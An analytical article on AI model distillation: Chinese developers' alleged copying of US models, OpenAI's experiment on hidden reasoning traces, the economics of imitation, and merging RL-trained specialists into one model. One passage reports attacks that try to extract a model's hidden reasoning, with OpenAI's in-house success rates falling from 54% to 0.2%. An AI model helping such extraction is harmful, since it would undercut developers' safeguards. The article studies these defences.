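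A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Nobody has run the experiment that would settle this question, which is to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS puts the cost of such runs at hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the base model nor the data. Comparing finished models doesn't help much. CNAS notes that Chinese models score closer to American ones on tests such as SWE-bench Verified than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Distillation could produce this pattern, but so could a decision to concentrate on commercially useful skills.

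### OpenAI's test of hidden traces

OpenAI shows users only a summary of its models' reasoning. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which it published in November 2026, describes an experiment on how much the full reasoning would help someone copying a model. OpenAI had an Astra-class model, from the same tier as its flagship GPT-6 Astra, work through programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. It then used SFT to train two copies of one pretrained student, one on what an ordinary user would see, including the summaries, and the other on the exact reasoning traces. Both copies then had a light round of RL.

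OpenAI tested the students before and after RL. One of its two tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browser components. The scores below come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report that reproduces figures from OpenAI's charts. The budget is the most text a student could write, measured in weighted tokens.

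| Stage | Budget | Test | Summaries | Exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | about 520,000 | ExploitBench | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| After SFT | about 520,000 | SEC-bench Pro | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| After RL | about 520,000 | ExploitBench | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| After RL | about 520,000 | SEC-bench Pro | 30.6 | 38.4 |
| After RL | about 16,000 | ExploitBench | 18.0 | 13.6 |

With the largest budget, the student trained on exact traces stayed ahead after RL, by 10 points on one test and 8 on the other. With the small budget, it fell behind on ExploitBench. Press accounts disagree about the budgets in between. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the exact-trace student led after RL only at the maximum budget. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the advantage persisted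 at "higher inference budgets", which suggests more than one. The figures in the table are consistent with both accounts.

A plausible explanation for the reversal is that exact traces teach a student model to write long answers, which helps only if it has room to finish them. Li and colleagues' student models for mathematics also wrote much longer answers after training on long traces.

OpenAI concluded that protecting the traces can limit the transfer of cyber abilities, but a follower can still do a lot without them. After a light round of RL, the student trained on summaries scored 26.2 and 30.6, well above the 20.3 and 13.3 that the student trained on the traces had scored before RL. RL therefore raised scores more than access to the hidden traces did. Both students learned from an Astra-class model, though, so the experiment can't show how either would have done without distillation.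 OpenAI tested one student and one training recipe, and said it would continue with others.

Two months earlier, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), who were outside OpenAI, had reached a more pessimistic conclusion. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, they found that data easily obtained from commercial models could, after RL, improve a student's reasoning as much as the full hidden traces. They argue that a defence probably won't work if it reveals enough to reconstruct approximate traces. The two results may differ because of the tasks, students or budgets.

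Both support testing a defence after RL rather than straight after distillation. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* proposes a check that needs less compute: measuring the distilled student's pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. This indicates how much later RL could improve the student, which is why VibeThinker's developers chose their checkpoints by pass@k.

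### How far behind are the open models?

Many of the accused companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that the lag between open-weight models and the frontier had stayed roughly constant, although the gap in training compute had grown. It guessed, with low confidence, that Chinese developers had kept pace because the overall compute gap hadn't changed much. We would also expect a constant lag if followers copied each new model as it appeared, so the trend can't show which explanation is right. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, thinks the gap between US and Chinese AI may be widening.

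The size of the lag depends on the test. In Xu and colleagues' comparisons, Zhipu's GLM-5 came out three months after Gemini 3 Pro and beat it on AIME 2026, but trailed it by about 4 points on OJBench and 6 on GPQA.

On some narrow tasks there may be no lag. In November 2026 the security company A Security tested how well seven models could find weaknesses planted in web applications built for the test, which no model could have trained on. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the weaknesses in every run, at $0.81 per confirmed finding. GLM-5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86%, and Gemini cost $9.54 per finding. Each application had 14 weaknesses, so the difference between 93% and 86% is one weakness. The closed models came only from Google, xAI and OpenAI, and the costs covered only part of the system.

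Open models also make distillation harder to stop. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today* that the best of them are now strong enough to serve as teachers, so a developer may not need Claude or GPT. CNAS warns that once one Chinese company has distilled a US model's abilities into its own model and released it, the others can distil from that.

### What copying does to the leaders

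If followers can copy a model quickly, paying to develop it becomes less attractive. Epoch AI connects this to the economist Kenneth Arrow's work on research incentives. Suppose a leader spends $10 billion on a model that stays useful for 18 months. The model earns $1 billion a month until a rival matches it and $200 million a month afterwards. A 12-month lead brings in $13.2 billion, a 6-month lead brings in $8.4 billion, and the leader breaks even at 8 months. Distillation that cuts the lead from 12 months to 9 reduces profit from $3.2 billion to $0.8 billion, but the model is still worth building.

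Real companies don't publish these numbers, but copying hasn't visibly stopped them from investing. Epoch AI describes the US data-centre construction under way in 2026 as larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks. Followers still pay for much of their own research. MiniMax and Zhipu, for example, use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. Distillation may weaken followers' incentives too. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who used o1's answers warned that relying on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

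Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that companies that distil US models "can never get ahead of us" (Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*, 2026). Epoch AI's argument supports his claim only for a company that does nothing but distil, and none of the accused companies does only that. DeepSeek, for example, developed a new RL method for R1.

Leading developers are making their models harder to copy. OpenAI reports that attempts to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra at its launch, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI ran these tests itself, using six attacking models. Its new rules also forbid customers from using its models to grade or select training data for a competing model, which covers the uses in RL that CNAS describes.

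The defences inconvenience ordinary customers. Some developers have to redesign their applications, or their models may lose earlier reasoning and have to repeat it. Anthropic introduced similar measures in October and estimated that they wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI gave no such figure.

Leaders could also offer their best models only to selected customers, or keep them inside the company. Interconnected argues that this would be a temporary setback for the Chinese developers that rely on distillation. Delaying release wouldn't necessarily lengthen the leader's commercial advantage, since a follower that starts copying on release day would still need the same time to catch up. But the leader's researchers would have the model to themselves for several months. Epoch AI considers the resulting boost to research at most noticeable in early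 2026, and expects it to grow enough within a few years that it could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same.

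## Can distillation help produce the next frontier model?

The company with the best model has no stronger model to learn from, but it can make its own teachers by training copies of its model with RL, each in a single field such as programming. Several developers of very large models did this in 2026 and then distilled these specialists into one general model. If such a model outperformed every earlier one, distillation would have helped advance the absolute frontier.

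### How a teacher scores the student's own text

Most of these developers use on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own text by computing how probable it would have made each token. At each position, training reduces the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

reverse KL = Σᵥ s(v) ln( s(v) / t(v) )

The sum is over every token v that could come next. Here s(v) is the student's probability of v, and t(v) is the teacher's. The sum is zero when the two probabilities are equal for every token, and positive otherwise.

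Suppose the student has reached the point in the problem about the sum of square roots where it must choose a method.

| Next step | Student | Teacher | Contribution to reverse KL | ln(t/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus | 20% | 60% | −0.22 | +1.10 |
| Geometry | 10% | 30% | −0.11 | +1.10 |
| Trial and error | 70% | 10% | +1.36 | −1.95 |

The total is 1.03, and it is positive only because the student uses trial and error too often.

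A model's vocabulary can exceed 100,000 tokens, so computing the whole sum at every position takes a lot of computation. Many developers instead use only the token that the student wrote, give it the value in the last column, and update the student as they would in RL. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes this as a one-line change to GRPO, the RL algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1. In ordinary RL, every token in an attempt gets the same value, which depends on the final answer. If an attempt has nine good steps and one bad step that makes the answer wrong, RL makes all ten less likely, while a good teacher can give only the bad step a low value.

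The student writes the text because its own mistakes matter most. Suppose it decides that 289 can only be factored as 17 × 17, which leads to n = 0. A strong teacher rarely makes that mistake, so its traces rarely show how to recover from it. According to *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the weakness of SFT on a teacher's traces is that the student gets no guidance on the situations its own errors lead to. In on-policy distillation, the teacher also scores what the student writes after the mistake.

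Hugging Face reports that, by Alibaba's figures, this method took about a tenth of the GPU hours that RL took for its small Qwen3 models and gave better results. Thinking Machines also matched an RL baseline with a fraction of the compute. Both comparisons leave out the compute used to train the teacher. When the teacher is a specialist that the developer has just trained by RL, the total should include that compute.

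### Merging specialists into one model

RL in one field tends to erode a model's skills in others, and RL on several fields at once can make them interfere with each other. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi tested ways around both problems. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and trained three copies of it by RL, one each for mathematics, following instructions and fixing software bugs. They then compared ways of combining the three skills in one model. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is the level of the model before RL and 1 is the level of each specialist in its own field.

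| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| On-policy distillation from the specialists | 0.94 |
| RL on all three fields at once | 0.88 |
| Adding together the specialists' parameter changes | 0.86 |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | 0.82 |
| RL on one field after another | 0.78 |
| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 0.33 |

The second row shows the model trained without the distillation step. This is the ablation needed to test the claim about the frontier, though the model is far from the frontier. Distillation's lead is small. In three of five tests, the distilled model beat the model that was trained by RL on all fields. It lost the other two, including AIME 2025, where it scored 51.5 and the RL model scored 52.7. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs, the distilled model led by 50.4 to 48.8, or eight bugs, and each model attempted each bug only once.

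Distillation didn't save compute overall, either. The student reached its specialists' level after about 25,000 attempts at instruction following and 30,000 at bug-fixing, while RL on all fields needed 150,000 to 180,000 attempts per field to come close. But training each specialist had already taken 150,000 to 175,000 attempts, so the distillation route used about as much RL as the alternative, plus the compute for merging.

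For a large company, the method's division of work may matter more than a few benchmark points. Each team can train its own specialist with its own settings, and if one run fails, only that run has to start again. Over a year, the extra experiments could add up to a better model, but comparing finished models wouldn't measure that benefit.

### The large models that use it

Xiaomi applied the method to MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters, and DeepSeek applied it to V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company trained its previous model by RL on a mixture of fields, but for V4 replaced this stage entirely with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialist models. DeepSeek says that this avoids the losses common in mixed RL, but its account of the distillation stage includes no comparison with a V4 trained that way.

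Other changes could explain V4's improvement. V4-Pro has over twice as many parameters as V3.2, a new design and more pre-training data. Before any specialist training, its base model scored 55.2 on a set of factual questions, compared with 28.3 for V3.2's base model. DeepSeek estimates that the finished model is about three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning, so V4 doesn't show that distillation can advance the frontier.

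NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes SFT, RL and a first round of distillation as preparation, followed by specialist training and repeated merging. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports two safeguards for a later model. First, the student matches a frozen copy of itself for 10% of its training, which keeps it from drifting. Second, NVIDIA replaces the teacher's probabilities with a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% frozen student. This makes each correction smaller, and many small corrections are more stable than a few drastic ones. With the figures in the table above, the target probability for trial and error would be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 70% = 58%, and its penalty would shrink from −1.95 to −0.19.

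NVIDIA's smaller Lightning model skipped the merging stage, but it differs from Super in too many ways to serve as a control.

Developers disagree about how much of the teacher's distribution a student needs. DeepSeek uses all of it because it found that scoring only the written token makes training noisy and often unstable. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests that the full distribution may matter more when a developer merges many specialists. But *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven specialists by scoring only the written token. Ma and colleagues also did slightly better by scoring only that token (0.94) than by matching the teacher's 64 most probable tokens (0.91).

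### Repairs, hints and joint training

Developers can also use distillation to recover skills that a model loses during training. Hugging Face reports that Zhipu trained GLM-5 in several successive stages of RL, then distilled from an earlier checkpoint to recover skills that the later stages had weakened. This returns those skills to a level the model had already reached, but the model can still end up better overall than any earlier checkpoint because it also keeps the gains from the later stages.

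A teacher can also be the same model with more information. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, adds a hint about the desired behaviour to its model's input and uses the model with the hint as the teacher. The student learns to behave that way without the hint.

Meta used joint training for Llama 4, which it announced in April 2025. It trained a mid-sized model, Maverick, partly on the token probabilities of Behemoth, a much larger model that was still in training. Because Meta computed these probabilities during pre-training, the computation used to run Behemoth served both projects. The smaller model benefited, so this is more like using R1 to teach smaller students than like merging.

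### Does a merged model beat its specialists?

*DeepSeek-V4* describes the purpose of merging as combining abilities. A student that only imitates can at best match each teacher, but some merged models have outperformed their teachers. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares the merged model with the best teacher on twelve tests. The table shows seven of them, leaving out the five where the "teacher" was just the student before merging. Tau2-Bench tests customer-service tasks, and BrowseComp tests searching the web for hard-to-find facts.

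| Test | Before merging | Specialist | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT 2025 | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Tau2-Bench | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Tau2-Bench (Telecom) | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The merged model led on five of the seven tests, by 1.8 points at most. Ma and colleagues add an eighth test, of instruction following, where it scored 66.7 and its specialist scored 68.9. The five leads are small enough to be partly chance, and distillation may not have produced them. By default, Xiaomi combined the teacher's score for each token with an ordinary RL reward for good answers, and that reward lets a student improve where its teacher can't help. In the 30B experiment, where the training objective contained only the teacher's scores, the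 merged model trailed its specialists on four of five tests.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide a clearer case in *Train4Merge*. They trained copies of a 9B Qwen model to specialize in operating phone apps, solving geometry problems with diagrams, or finding items on a screen. They trained one set of specialists with RL and another with SFT, then merged each set into a fresh copy of the original model.

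| Model | Phone tasks | Geometry | Finding items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.7 | 79.7 | 65.2 |
| RL specialists | 23.4 | 84.2 | 67.7 |
| Merged from RL specialists | 23.9 | 86.5 | 69.7 |
| SFT specialists | 22.8 | 88.5 | 68.2 |
| Merged from SFT specialists | 19.9 | 89.7 | 67.3 |

The student merged from the RL specialists beat each specialist in that specialist's own field. On phone tasks it led by two successes in 351 attempts, which is no real difference, but its other two leads are larger. Huang and colleagues reported each student's best checkpoint, chosen by its scores on these same tests, which favours the students. They had also picked specialists of similar strength rather than the strongest they could train. Their SFT specialist in geometry scored 88.5, higher than the student merged from the RL specialists.

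Reverse KL is one possible reason some students beat their teachers. In the earlier example, calculus alone solved 90% of problems, while the teacher's mixture of three methods solved 71%. A student that copied this mixture perfectly would also solve 71%, but one that drifts towards calculus will do better. Reverse KL penalises this drift less than SFT does. For a student that uses calculus 98% of the time and each of the other methods 1%, the penalty is 0.42 under reverse KL and 0.96 under the equivalent measure for SFT.

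How much a student learns depends on how its teacher was trained, not only on the teacher's score. On phone tasks, students recovered 110% of the RL specialist's gain over the starting model but only 44% of the SFT specialist's. RL had moved the specialists' parameters only a fifth to two-fifths as far as SFT had, and Huang and colleagues think a student learns more easily from a teacher close to its own starting point. This fits Xiaomi's results. Only one of its seven specialists, the one for BrowseComp, was trained by SFT, and MiMo-V2-Flash copied that one worst.

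Ma and colleagues found a more extreme case when they replaced their mathematics specialist with a much stronger model, Qwen3-235B, as the teacher. The student's score on AIME 2025 fell from 51.5 to 45.6, almost exactly where it had started. When they used the 64 most probable tokens at each position instead of the written one, training collapsed and the score fell to 0.9. A developer therefore can't assume that a stronger model will be a better teacher for merging, which limits what a rival's model could add at this stage.

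Merging can also go badly wrong even when the teachers are suitable. *P²-MOPD* (2026) reports that one test score fell from 44.1 to 5.2 after a plain merge, while the specialist scored 59.0. Giving the student a better starting point raised the score after merging to 48.9.

### Problems outside the training data

A frontier model has to solve problems it wasn't trained on, and merged models look weakest on these. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) begins with a controlled test. The researchers pre-trained a small model on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 steps, used RL on problems with 11 to 14 steps to turn it into a teacher, and distilled the teacher into a copy of the pre-trained model. The student made 93% to 96% of the teacher's gain on the 11-to-14-step problems, but only 76% to 86% on problems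 with 15 to 17 steps, which neither had trained on.

They then trained an 8B Qwen3 model on fairly easy mathematics and tested it on harder competitions. Students nearly matched their teachers on the easy tests, but on the hard ones they scored an average of 8.6 points below the model they had started from. Their specialist teachers had fallen by 11.4 points, so distillation had reduced the damage that RL did. Students of a stronger 32B teacher matched it almost exactly on the easy tests but still finished 3 points below their starting level on the hard ones.

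Wang and colleagues also tested tasks that need two skills at once, such as programming that involves reading a very long document. Merged students had improved at the separate skills but scored 18% to 24% lower than the best teacher on the combined tasks.

The students trained on narrow data, such as grade-school problems, while large developers use far more varied tasks. When Wang and colleagues combined better teachers with broader data, the losses on harder problems disappeared, so the weakness isn't inherent in the method. But much of a frontier model's value comes from long jobs that mix skills, and a developer who tested a merged model only on each specialist's own benchmarks would miss a loss on those jobs.

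### The loop that could raise the frontier

Merging combines abilities that the specialists already have. To go beyond those abilities, a developer could alternate RL and distillation, with each making the other more effective.

Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 1% of its attempts. A group of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of containing a success, so the model will learn slowly from the problem through RL. If the developer instead collects 256 attempts, the chance is 92%. SFT on the successes might raise the success rate to 10%, and a group of 16 would then contain a success 81% of the time. RL can now improve the model quickly, until it solves some harder problems about 1% of the time, and the process repeats. This requires a checker and enough compute to search, but no stronger teacher.

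DeepSeek built R1 in cycles of this kind. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) explain in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* that long RL runs become unstable and degrade a model's writing. DeepSeek therefore stopped RL after a while, collected traces from the improved model, trained the original checkpoint on them, and restarted RL from this better starting point. This kept the skills in the traces without the damage that RL had done to the parameters.

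R1-Zero had no traces to learn from, so its gain came from RL. DeepSeek reports that its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1, after the cycles of distillation, scored 79.8%, less than one problem higher. The cycles did more to make R1's reasoning readable and extend it to other kinds of task than to raise this score. In competition mathematics, at least, RL produced the new ability, which distillation mostly preserved.

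The best-known example of this type of loop is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017), which learned Go without any human games. A neural network suggested moves, and a search program used the network to explore about 1,600 continuations before each move. The search played better than the network alone, so DeepMind trained the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner. The improved network made the search stronger, and the cycle repeated. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Researchers call this method expert iteration. Its training step is distillation, with the network as the student and the network plus search as the teacher.

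This is good evidence that distillation can help produce a system stronger than any before it. But Go provides endless new games, each with a certain winner, while a language model needs new problems and a reliable checker for each. The loop should therefore work best in mathematics and programming, and worst where only an expert can judge an answer. Language models also usually search by making many attempts at a problem, which is much less efficient than AlphaGo Zero's exploration of moves.

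*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes merging as part of such a loop, in which merged students become the starting point for stronger specialists. Ma and colleagues tried one extra round on their 30B model. New specialists in mathematics and instruction following raised the average score to 1.03, and merging them gave 0.99, up from 0.94 but still slightly below the first specialists' average. In mathematics, the new specialist scored 54.3 on AIME 2025, no better than the first one's 54.8. One extra round is too few to show whether the gains would continue, but these results look more like a return to the original level than the start of continued improvement.

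The form of distillation may also limit gains from later rounds of RL. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) compares students trained by reverse KL with students trained by forward KL, the measure SFT uses. In one experiment, the reverse-KL student began RL at about 45% on MATH-500 and fell to 36%, while the forward-KL student began at 40% and rose to 45%. Reverse KL had made the first student's answers less varied, which left RL with fewer alternatives to explore. A developer planning another round of RL may do better to choose the student that scores lower before it, much as VibeThinker's developers chose checkpoints by pass@k.

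### Can a small model improve a larger one?

If small models could teach larger ones, developers could run the expensive experiments on small models and still advance the frontier. Cetin and colleagues gave a 7B model each problem with its solution and trained it by RL to write an explanation. The reward rose with the probability that a second small model assigned to the solution after reading the explanation. It fell if the explanation contained steps to which the second model gave very low probability, which stopped the 7B model from simply repeating the answer.

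A 32B student fine-tuned on the 7B teacher's explanations of about 17,000 problems scored 66.7 on AIME 2024, compared with 63.3 for Bespoke-32B, which had learned from R1's traces. With only 1,000 examples, the scores were 60.0 and 46.7. The 7B teacher was trained from a chat model that had scored 10.0 on the same exam, so a model can explain solutions that it couldn't find. But the teacher needed a known solution to every problem, and neither student came near R1's 79.8.

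Liang, Wang and colleagues tried a different kind of transfer in *Allspark* (September 2026). A small model and a frozen copy of itself took turns extending one reasoning trace, and then the frozen copy wrote the answer. RL updated only the trainable model, which learned to write passages that helped its partner. The researchers then replaced the frozen copy with a much larger model, without further training. Because the models exchange ordinary text, the partner can come from any company.

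The small model was Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small, which uses 12 billion parameters per token. On 96 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, the full-size Inkling model scored 78.1% alone at its best setting and 81.6% with Inkling-Small's help. Inkling-Small also raised the score of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 by 11.5 points, and that of Nemotron 3 Ultra by 17.7 points at medium reasoning effort and 5.2 points at full effort.

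Some of the larger gains may come from the way Liang and colleagues ran the test. When a pair of models reached the length limit, the program ended the reasoning and asked for an answer, but a model working alone had to finish without that prompt. A model that often ran out of room would have gained from the prompt as well as from its partner. The puzzles also came from ARC-AGI-2's public training set, not its hidden test.

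In a smaller experiment, the trained helper barely changed the scores of a 4B Qwen model, which gave one fewer correct answer out of 128 in mathematics and two more in logical reasoning. An untrained helper lowered both scores, so the training clearly mattered.

Allspark isn't distillation in the usual sense, because the large model's parameters never change and a user has to run both models. If its gains hold up, the pair could outperform the best single model and raise the absolute frontier, though it would cost more to run. Liang and colleagues also describe methods that change the larger model. One compares a small model's probabilities before and after RL and uses the difference to reward the larger model as it writes.

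### What closed developers have disclosed

Hugging Face writes that most frontier laboratories began merging specialist models in 2026. Its examples come from developers that publish their models or methods, including DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Zhipu and NVIDIA. Liang and colleagues add Moonshot's Kimi K3. Google disclosed that it distils its small, open Gemma 3 models from a larger teacher, but that is compression, the older use of distillation.

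OpenAI and Anthropic publish much less about training. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it said that synthetic data had contributed to the model's pre-training, which suggests that an earlier model taught a later one, as may also have happened with o3. It didn't say how much this teaching contributed. Both companies have very likely tried merging specialists, since the method is public and they run more RL than anyone. But they may have found that RL on all fields at once works as well for them, because they can run more of it. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, distillation led by 0.06 on a 30B model, but no developer has published the same comparison for a frontier model.
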